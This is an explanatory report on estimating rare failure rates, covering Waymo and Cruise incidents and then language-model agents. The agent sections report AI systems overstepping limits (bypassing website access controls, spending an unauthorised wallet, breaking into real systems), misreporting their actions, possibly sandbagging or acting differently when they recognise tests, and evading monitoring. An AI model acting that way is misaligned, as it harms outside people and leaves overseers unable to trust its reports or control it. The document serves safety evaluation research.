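One failure proves that the conditional failure probability is above zero, but gives very little information about how far above. Suppose a car has failed once in $n$ encounters with some scenario. If the expected number of failures were 0.05, there would be a 5% chance of seeing at least one. If it were 4.7, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no more than one. So even an assessor who knows $n$ can only narrow the failure rate to a range whose top is about 90 times its bottom. Someone who learns of the failure from the news usually doesn't know $n$.

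A case is much more useful for finding causes. The company's logs record what the car detected and what it planned to do, so engineers can often find the faulty step.

### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights with its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around its front and down its other side while students were getting off. On 17 October, NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), based on a single media report of the incident. Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week, so NHTSA thought similar incidents had likely happened before.

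Austin's school district soon reported 19 incidents to NHTSA, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, and asked Waymo to stop driving while students travel to and from school.

In its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributed the problem to a software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The software had long included a feature to keep the cars from getting in the way of buses. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, it sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way.

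Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles in July, before this fault existed. According to Waymo's filing, the failure was new. Koopman argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the failures, if new, undermine safety claims based on mileage, because the earlier miles were driven with different software.

Waymo's engineers noticed in October that their cars were passing stopped school buses more often. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo updated all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November and said they were now better than human drivers in these situations. But the Austin school district counted five more violations after Waymo reassured it about the update in a letter of 5 November. Some of those five may have involved cars that had not yet been updated. Waymo's formal recall, filed on 10 December, listed 12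 citations linked to the fault, the last on 14 November, and no collisions.

The violations continued, and Austin's total had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate, described one of them in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on a wide Austin street. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

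The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, but the wrong answer is a different problem from the one in the recall, so the November update could have worked as Waymo intended without preventing this incident.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall fixed the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Both that article and St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) report Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no school-bus citations since March.

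### Violations without a denominator

The update didn't end the Waymo fleet's school bus violations, but it may have made them much rarer. The fleet drove about 18 million miles between mid-September and 17 November 2025, and more than 100 million from then until the end of June 2026. If the cars had kept passing buses at the same rate per mile, about 85% of the incidents over both periods would have come after the update. NHTSA says "most" did, which could mean 55% or 95%, and it has kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

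The right measure of exposure here is the number of stopped school buses that the cars met, rather than miles driven, because a car meets no school buses at midnight or during the summer holidays. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for this number for every car. Austin's first 19 violations would be a failure rate of 1.9% if Waymo's cars had met 1,000 stopped buses there, and 0.019% if they had met 100,000.

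A comparison with human drivers has the same gap. Koopman estimates roughly that Waymo's record around school buses is "perhaps 10x worse" than that of human drivers, while Waymo says its updated cars do better than they do. Austin's buses carry cameras that catch every kind of vehicle, so an assessor could compare the two groups with

$$\text{relative rate} = \frac{\text{Waymo's share of violations}}{\text{Waymo's share of encounters with stopped buses}} .$$

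Suppose the cameras caught 9,500 vehicles (an invented total), including the 19 Waymo cars. Waymo's share of violations is then 0.2%. If its cars also make up 0.2% of the vehicles that meet stopped buses, they are no worse than human drivers. If they make up only 0.02%, they are ten times as likely to pass one illegally. Human drivers break this law too, and five of them passed the bus in the NTSB's report that morning, but one bus isn't enough to estimate their rate either.

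Waymo's reply about citations is a weaker claim than saying that its cars no longer illegally pass school buses. Police can issue a citation only if somebody records the violation. Waymo found the first event it traced to the fault through its own monitoring, and that event led to no citation. Koopman points out that reports from Atlanta depended on people seeing the violations. Schools also close for much of the summer, when fewer school buses are running. Still, with Austin's cameras running, several months of term without a citation suggest that the cars have improved.

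Even if none of Austin's 24 violations led to a collision, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a collision per violation is still about 12%. Waymo argues that the systems that detect people kept working while the cars drove past the buses. That is a good reason to expect a much lower chance, but it relies on the cars' record with pedestrians elsewhere, which isn't perfect around schools. Education Week (2026) reports that a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica in January 2026, leaving her with minor injuries.

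### Closed lanes and a hidden officer

Waymo's other recalls in 2026 also concerned situations that are rare in ordinary driving. In May, it recalled cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). In June, it recalled 3,871 cars that could enter closed freeway construction zones and keep driving at speed. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* traces that recall to incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May.

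Waymo gave two causes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Sometimes the software failed to recognise the construction zone, and sometimes it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second cause resembles the school-bus fault, because in both cases a sensible rule (keep out of the bus's way, steer clear of a hazard) overrode a more important one. A developer who tested each rule separately could easily miss such a conflict.

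Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy, but its cars again entered closed freeway lanes, eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Another car tried to overtake a rolling roadblock, in which police cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. It drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. Hogan recalls being confused by his first rolling roadblock, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police. The car did not work out what to do from the flashing lights and the swerving, as a driver who has never seen the manoeuvre can.

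California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo then stopped using freeways across the country. On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. For the recall involving closed lanes, it reported no collisions or injuries and had not finished a remedy.

The other recall involved officers directing traffic by hand, and it did follow a collision. Claims Journal reports that the car had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily hid the officer from view. Waymo finished updating its software on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

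A case like this is most useful as the starting point for a test, because engineers can use it to identify which quantity to vary in simulation. Here, they would vary how long the officer stays hidden.

### When one condition stops many cars

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions without working lights, sometimes several at the same junction, and added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

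A few days later, Waymo explained that its cars normally treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to cross. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that the remote workers fell behind, and some cars stood in the road until they got an answer. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they would cross with less delay.

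A backlog of this kind can appear suddenly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 remote workers serve 1,000 cars and need 30 seconds for each request, so they can answer 40 a minute. On a normal evening, each car asks once an hour, which makes about 17 requests a minute, and hardly any car has to wait. In a power cut, each car asks after every ten minutes of driving. The workers can then keep only 400 cars moving, since 400 cars produce 40 requests a minute. The other 600 stand still, and each request takes about 15 minutes. A sixfold rise in requests per driving hour has increased the number of stopped cars from about eight to 600.

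Human drivers also make mistakes at dark junctions, but they don't all wait for the same 20 people. Shared software can also make many cars fail together, because a fault in one car is present in every car that runs the same version. If 1,000 drivers each have an independent 0.1% chance of blocking a street on a given evening, they block an average of one street per evening. A fleet of 1,000 cars with a 0.1% chance of all stopping at once has the same average. But more than six of the drivers block a street on only about one evening in 12,000, while the whole fleet stops on about one evening in 1,000, or roughly once every three years. When the whole fleet stops, an ambulance crew that could have driven around one stopped car may find no clear route.

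A developer can't distinguish these two cases by their average failure rate. The developer has to look for shared causes directly, for example by simulating a power cut across the whole fleet, including the remote workers.

Shared software also lets a company fix a whole fleet quickly. Waymo repaired 3,067 cars in 12 days, faster than anyone could retrain that many human drivers. But the August release spread through the fleet in the same way, so the benefit of fast updates depends on how well they are checked before release.

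### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her, then stopped. It then started moving again with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

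Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find out why the car had moved. Exponent concluded that the software had misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car. The software was programmed to pull over out of traffic after that kind of collision. A camera on the side of the car captured the woman's legs throughout, but the software didn't keep track of her. Exponent thought that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

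Pulling over after a minor collision is normally good behaviour, so here, too, a sensible rule caused harm in a situation its designers had not foreseen. When Cruise recalled 950 cars that November, it estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver. At the estimated rates, the chance of at least one such crash over that distance was between 5% and 39%, so Cruise could easily have driven as far and seen no sign of the fault.

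The Waymo cases had milder consequences than the Cruise crash, and the companies also differed in what they disclosed. When Cruise's staff met regulators the day after the crash, they planned to play the full video instead of describing what happened. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to review its conduct, found that a poor internet connection interfered with the video in some meetings, and that the staff didn't tell the regulators that the car had dragged a pedestrian. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written report to NHTSA.

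California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly on the grounds that the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Cruise then stopped driverless operation nationwide. In 2024, it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, for which it paid another $500,000. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business that December.

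In its first report on the crash, Cruise described how its car braked for a pedestrian whom someone else had knocked into its path. Cruise left out the most important fact, that the car then drove on. Incident reports are therefore much better evidence when someone other than the developer has a record of the event, as Austin's school district does with its cameras.

### Events missing from crash statistics

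The crash data include the Cruise crash as one collision with a pedestrian, but not the January school-bus violation, because the car touched nobody. They also leave out a car that enters a closed lane without hitting anything, or one that stands at a dark junction until a remote worker replies.

Blocked emergency vehicles are probably the most serious omission, because the delay can harm someone far from the car. In August 2023, San Francisco's fire department reported that two stopped Cruise cars had delayed an ambulance carrying a badly injured pedestrian, who later died. Cruise disputed this and said the ambulance had room to pass. Even if the cars did delay it, nobody can say with confidence whether the patient would have lived without the delay. The same uncertainty applies to the dozens of other reports from the city's emergency services.

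Regulators could measure how long stopped robotaxis delay emergency vehicles instead of trying to prove harm in each case. Ambulances and fire engines record their positions, so a city could compare the minutes they lose behind stopped robotaxis with the minutes they lose behind other vehicles.

### Hidden gaps or inflated errors

Koopman sees the school-bus violations as a sign of gaps that don't show up in average crash rates. He asks what other serious hazards the companies have missed, and how anyone can trust the next announcement that a problem is fixed. He also notes that a human driver with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence.

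The comparison with one driver's licence is unfair in one respect, because the fleet drove about 18 million miles with the faulty release before the update was complete, which would take an average American driver more than 1,300 years. But the fleet is like a single driver when predicting what the next car will do, since every car would have made the same mistake in the same place.

The opposing view is that publicity exaggerates the importance of rare errors. A commenter on Koopman's article asked whether it would be worth accepting cars that are less safe in a few rare situations if they prevented many deaths and injuries overall, and added that most human drivers commit ten or more moving violations a day. Waymo made a similar point when it announced the recall, saying that its cars had a twelfth as many injury crashes with pedestrians as human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's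 *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). News coverage is lopsided, since the five human drivers who passed the bus on 12 January did not each make the news.

The evidence on total harm favors the second view, because violations that injure no one don't reduce Waymo's large advantage in injury crashes. But a city rarely has to choose between accepting the whole fleet and banning it. Waymo, for example, stopped driving on freeways and kept its service on other roads. A good average safety record also doesn't resolve Koopman's worry about repairs, because Waymo's cars still passed buses after the November update, which Waymo had validated before releasing it.

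It is harder to say whether Waymo should have agreed to stay off Austin's roads at school-run times. Waymo's own figures imply that every million miles driven by people instead of its cars would add about three injury crashes, most of them minor. Suppose that, at those times of day, the cars passed ten stopped buses per million miles. If the chance of a collision on each pass were at its upper bound of 12%, there would be 1.2 collisions per million miles, quite possibly with children. If the true chance were 0.1%, there would be one collision per 100 million miles, and the pause would do more harm than good. The decision depends on how often the cars pass stopped buses and how often that ends in a collision, and the incident reports give neither number.

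## Software agents built on language models

An AI agent built on a language model can write and run code, browse websites and operate other software for hours without anyone approving each step. Like the maker of a driverless car, its developer has to show that serious failures are rare enough, but on a larger scale. If an agent completes 10,000 test tasks without a serious failure, the $3/n$ rule gives a 95% upper bound of 3 failures in 10,000 tasks. At that rate, 100 million real tasks would produce 30,000 failures. To lower the bound to one failure in 100 million tasks, the developer would need to run 300 million test tasks without a serious failure.

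A developer can run far more test tasks than test drives, because thousands of copies of an agent can work at once. But the rule also depends on assumptions about the tests, several of which are much less plausible for agents than for cars.

### Which assumptions break

The developer of a driverless taxi decides which streets belong to its operational domain, but a general-purpose agent has no fixed domain, because people can give it any task they can describe and they keep finding new uses after release. The agent's developer therefore can't assume that the test tasks come from the same mix as the real ones. Suppose a website refuses access in an average of one test task out of 10,000 but one real task out of 100, and the agent bypasses the refusal half the time. The agent would have a 61% chance of passing all 10,000 tests, but in 100 million real tasks it would bypass a refusal about 500,000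 times.

Developers also have no agreed unit of exposure. They could count conversations, tasks, hours or tool calls (single operations on other software, such as opening a file). *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) notes that a typical agent task can involve hundreds of tool calls. The $3/n$ rule, applied to tasks, assumes that test tasks are as risky on average as real ones. If the risk builds up with each call, 10,000 tasks of ten calls each without a failure give a bound of 3 failures per 100,000 calls. The bound for a task of 500 calls is then a 1.5% chance of failure, 50 times the 0.03% bound for a ten-call task.

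Some users of AI systems look for requests that make the system fail, and when one succeeds, others can copy the request. In the sum $\sum_i f_i\,p_i$, the frequency $f_i$ therefore rises where the failure probability $p_i$ is high, so a frequency measured before release may soon be far too low. Traffic officers, by contrast, don't become more common when a car handles them badly. An attacker can also learn from each failed attempt, so the attempts aren't independent. Even an attacker who learns nothing has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000 attempts if each has a one-in-10,000 chance.

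### When the model recognises the test

All the bounds from testing depend on the system behaving the same way in tests as in use. Volkswagen's engineers programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests, but a language model may learn to distinguish tests from real use without anyone intending it.

Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests as tests and never fails those, but fails 1% of the tasks it takes to be real. Only about 100 of 10,000 tests would seem real to it, so it would have a 37% chance of passing them all. If it then took all 100 million real tasks to be real, it would fail about a million of them, a failure rate about 33 times the bound.

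Williams and colleagues at OpenAI measured how well the company's model GPT-5.2 recognizes tests. They gave records of its work to separate copies of the model and asked whether each record came from a test or from real use. They also searched its written reasoning for signs that it was thinking about being tested or about how someone would oversee its work. The last two rows of the table cover tests for scheming and for cheating on tasks.

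| Sign of test recognition | Tests | Real conversations |
|---|---:|---:|
| A separate copy judges the record to be a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model's reasoning mentions being tested | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| The model's reasoning discusses oversight | 62–76% | 0.12% |

The first row measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, often from obvious clues such as an exam-style question. It probably overstates how often the model thinks about tests while working. The second row may understate how often this happens, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. None of the rows measures how much recognising a test changes the model's behaviour.

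The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether they improved because of better training or because they detected that they were being tested. Both explanations fit the test results, but only better training would make the models safer in real use.

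### Extrapolating from the worst requests

A test can reveal more if it measures how close each request came to causing a failure. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request may produce a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance of a harmful answer the request's elicitation probability. They use the highest probabilities in a small test to predict the highest probability among many more requests.

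Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one request in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that for large $n$ it roughly follows

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k} ,$$

where they fit $C$ and $k$ to the ten highest values in the test. Suppose that one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-8}$ and one in 1,000 has one above $10^{-4}$. A tenfold increase in $n$ has halved the exponent, from 8 to 4. If the pattern continues, one request in 10,000 will exceed $10^{-2}$, and one in 100,000 will exceed $10^{-1}$. A developer who recorded one answer to each of 1,000 requests would almost certainly see no failure. Yet among 100,000 requests there would probably be one that works about 10% of the time, and a user who repeated it 20 times would have an 88% chance of success.

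To measure such small probabilities, Jones and colleagues mostly used one fixed harmful answer per topic. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so they could calculate the probability of the whole answer without waiting for the model to produce it. They generated requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, fitted the curve to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a sample of 100 to 1,000 requests, and predicted the highest among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample.

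Jones and colleagues also tested whether a model would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They generated 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as those for a medical or sales assistant, and asked the model multiple-choice questions under them. Their prediction of the highest probability of such a choice was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. Developers most need a forecast when no instructions in the test have made the bad choice more likely than the good one. In those cases, the errors were 14 and 18 points, respectively.

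These results support extrapolation by a factor of up to 1,000, but going from 10,000 tests to 100 million tasks requires a factor of 10,000. Jones and colleagues also drew test and deployment requests from the same source, and their simulated attackers did not adapt to failures. The method therefore helps with the gap in scale, but not with new uses or determined attackers. A multiple-choice answer is also much simpler than an agent's work over hundreds of tool calls.

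### Making rare outputs common

Research on low-probability estimation began in 2024 with the narrower problem of estimating how often a model's next token (a word or part of a word) will be a particular one that it almost never produces, given a known source of inputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Some methods use importance sampling on the inputs.

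Another method uses the model's internal state just before it picks a token. It splits the state for each input into a part relevant to the target token and a remainder, then combines parts from different inputs. From 10,000 inputs it can make 100 million combinations, so it can estimate probabilities far below one in 10,000. But it treats the two parts as independent when it ensures only that they are uncorrelated. This biases the estimate, much as drawing speed and gap separately does when simulating cut-ins.

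Importance sampling also works on whole answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses it to estimate the chance that a given request produces a harmful answer. Pernice and Aranguri draw answers from a mixture of the model and a variant that has less safety training and misbehaves more often. On Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, they estimated the frequency of rare harmful behaviours with 30 times fewer runs than plain sampling. If the saving were the same for a one-in-a-million behaviour, the 100 million runs needed for a 10% standard error would fall to about 3.3 million.

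Replacing the model with a less safe variant would make the weights of long answers very uneven, as happens in long driving scenarios. Mixing the two models reduces this problem.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers can test a new model on requests people have already made instead of guessing what they will ask. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations from users who allowed this, removed identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. They then had a new model write the next reply and another model grade it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies was their forecast of how often the new model would misbehave after release. Once it was released, they graded its real conversations in the same way to check the forecast.

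The researchers compared forecasts with observed rates of misbehaviour for three releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. For the latest release, GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the observed rates. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate, and the correlation between the two was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When an observed rate changed by at least half from one model to the next, the forecast got the direction right 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's usual tests also covered, the replays predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts.

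The correlation overstates how well the replays predict misbehaviour, because some kinds are much more common than others in every model. Overall, the replays did about as well as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. They were more accurate than that assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds, and for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed substantially. They are therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is also when a developer most needs a warning.

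The largest error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2. At these rates, 100 million replies would include 35,200 cases instead of the expected 1,700.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference between the replayed and real rates could only come from the replay software. The software caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the worst remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

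Copying the environment is hardest for agents, and the forecasts above left out OpenAI's coding agent and its business customers. An agent's next step depends on files, websites and other software that may have changed since the original task. If the developer lets an unreleased agent act on live systems, the test can cause the harm it is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model simulate the tools' responses for coding tasks, using about 120,000 records of work by OpenAI employees. A third model compared each simulated record with the real one to identify which was real. At first it chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. When the simulator could consult the original record, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

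Replays also seem to reduce test recognition. On all three measures in the table, rates in replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones. Outside researchers can replay public conversations instead. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent records.

But replaying ordinary use can still miss rare failures. A million replays will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. Williams and colleagues also searched GPT-5.4's real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour that occurred in at least about 0.003% of them, and found none. A kind that is slightly rarer could still occur almost 3,000 times in 100 million conversations.

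Some failures appear only after release. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how a language model can find them by examining how users respond. The method works best for mistakes that annoy users, and less well when users don't notice the failure or are pleased with the result.

### Incidents that developers have published

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its models by 16 October 2026, the earliest from January and the latest from 6 October. In one, an agent got past the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, an agent spent cryptocurrency from a wallet it had no permission to use. In both cases, the agent's written reasoning included doubts about whether the action was acceptable before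 the agent went ahead.

Like the school-bus reports, these cases prove that failures are possible but don't give a rate. The six cases that OpenAI published on 16 September all came from training or testing, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, so dividing six by the number of customers' tasks would not give a failure rate for customer use.

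The cases also show how long a failure can go unnoticed. The four that OpenAI added in October all dated from June, but the company found three of them only in August or September. A developer checking the record in July would have counted at most one of the four. In the hospital case, an automated grader had marked some of the agent's answers correct and did not consistently flag the behaviour.

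If a grader catches only a share $d$ of failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after $n$ tests with no detected failures rises from $3/n$ to $3/(nd)$. With a grader that catches one failure in ten, 10,000 such tests would allow up to 300,000 failures in 100 million tasks. The missed failures may also become more common. Forlini quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who argues that when a scoring program misses cheating in training, it rewards the cheating and makes it more likely.

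Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four tests in which its models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 records, and the fourth in a set that this scan had left out. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

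Three incidents in 141,000 records is a rate of one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is one in 120 million. To estimate the conditional failure probability, Anthropic would instead have to count only the runs in which a model had an offensive task and an accidental internet connection. The larger scan included many tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, which makes the rate much lower but doesn't mean the model is any safer in the dangerous situation.

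The larger scan found the four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it works. But a scan that misses half of all such incidents would have a 6% chance of finding all four.

The nine failures in AISI's 43 runs come closer to a conditional failure probability. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 10% to 36%. This estimate applies only to that exercise, with the usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off, but it shows that a model can fail often in one situation even if serious incidents are extremely rare overall.

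*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, collects cases from many sources. In 25 cases, an agent exceeded the limits of its task and engaged in some deception. None of these agents took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence from their logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. However, an agent that did erase the evidence would be much less likely to appear on the list.

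### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers also have to judge the risk of catastrophes that have never happened, which they can't estimate by counting incidents. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low. One reason it gave was that the models probably can't do much harm covertly. Another was that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, given experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately flawed training, how Anthropic trained the current models, and test results.

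These lines of evidence are not independent. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If they do, the test results are weaker evidence, and so is any reassurance about earlier models that came from similar tests. An assessor who multiplied together the probabilities that each line of evidence is misleading would therefore be too confident that the system is safe.

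In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or training. The reviewers doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

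Their doubt about detection makes a reassuring result much weaker evidence. Suppose Anthropic's methods would indicate low risk 95% of the time if the risk were low and 80% of the time if it were high. An assessor who started with even odds would be only 54% confident that the risk was low after a reassuring result. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues more generally that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. She adds that good scores on alignment benchmarks may mean only that training taught the models to do well on them.

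A model's limited capability can also be evidence that it is safe. If it can't carry out an attack, the developer doesn't need to estimate the tiny rate at which it would try. But the developer has to show this inability again for every more capable model, and a model might perform below its ability if it detects the test.

A record of use without disasters is a weaker substitute. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, on the model Claude Opus 4.6, METR based its confidence partly on weeks of public use without a major incident. In January 2026, an early version of that model had carried out one of the four break-ins during testing, but Anthropic did not discover this until August.

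The argument from limited capability may also be weakening. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. METR had much more access to non-public data for this review.

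## Combining the evidence and deciding on release

To decide on release, a developer has to combine statistics, simulations, staged tests, field studies and incident reports. Developers usually do this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The definition in UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, also requires the argument to be compelling, comprehensible and valid (quoted in Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023, *Building a Credible Case for Safety*).

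### A safety case for stopped school buses

Suppose a developer claims that its cars illegally pass a stopped school bus in Austin fewer than once in every 1,000 encounters (an invented target). To support this, the developer has to show that the car recognises the bus and its signals, stops, and stays stopped until the signals end. Waymo's cars failed at the last step, according to its recall report to NHTSA, so a test that ended once the car had stopped would have missed the fault.

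| Evidence | What it could supply | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly drawn simulations | 3,750 encounters without a failure, for a 95% upper bound of 0.08% | The simulated encounters match Austin's, and the simulated car fails when the real one would |
| Staged tests with real buses | A check that real sensors detect the lights and stop arms | The buses, light and traffic vary as they do on the road |
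| Driving logs | How often cars meet stopped buses, and from which direction | The logs include buses that the car failed to recognise |
| Cameras on the buses | Violations missing from the company's logs | The cameras work, and the district reports what they record |
| Incident reports | Past failures to add to the tests | Engineers have identified the right cause |

All five kinds of evidence must also apply to the software that the developer wants to release.

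A defeater is a finding that breaks the link between the evidence and the claim. The NTSB reported an example from 12 January 2026, when a remote worker's answer of "No" sent a Waymo car past a stopped bus. If the safety case covered only the software, the claim could be false even if every simulation and staged test were accurate.

To include the remote workers, let $p_s$ be the chance that the software fails by itself, $a$ the share of encounters in which the car requests help, and $b$ the chance of a wrong answer that sends the car past the bus. The total is at most

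$$p_s + ab .$$

If cars request help in 10% of encounters and workers give such an answer 1% of the time, these mistakes alone use up the allowance of one in 1,000. With 0.08% already allotted to the software, the developer has to show that $b$ is below 0.2%, which takes 1,500 correct answers in a row. The developer could instead change the design so that the car won't pass a stop arm its own cameras still detect, even if a worker answers "No".

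Waymo had tested its software on Austin's school buses in December 2025, a month before the remote worker's mistake, according to School Transportation News. Two days after the mistake, Austin reported another incident, involving a different make of bus on a special-needs route. NHTSA's investigation of the recall will also look for causes, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), and is now in effect a search for defeaters.

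The records have to be detailed enough to support the safety claim. A car can fail by passing a bus it should have stopped for or by stopping needlessly for a parked one, and a log that marks both as "wrong decision" can't show how often the dangerous kind occurs. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) analyse such records for a monitor that decides whether to override the car's planned action, and show that an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from vague records even when trying to use them cautiously. Even with a detailed log, if the monitor makes the car brake and nothing happens, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking.

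Small doubts can also add up. If an assessor has 5% doubt about each of the two bounds (on the software and on the remote workers) and 2% doubt about each of three assumptions, the total doubt could be as high as 16%.

### Favourable evidence

The people who write a safety case usually work for the company that wants to release the car. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's criticism that developers may build a safety case afterwards and include only the favourable evidence. In the school-bus example, a developer could present 3,750 clean simulations without mentioning a month of complaints from the school district.

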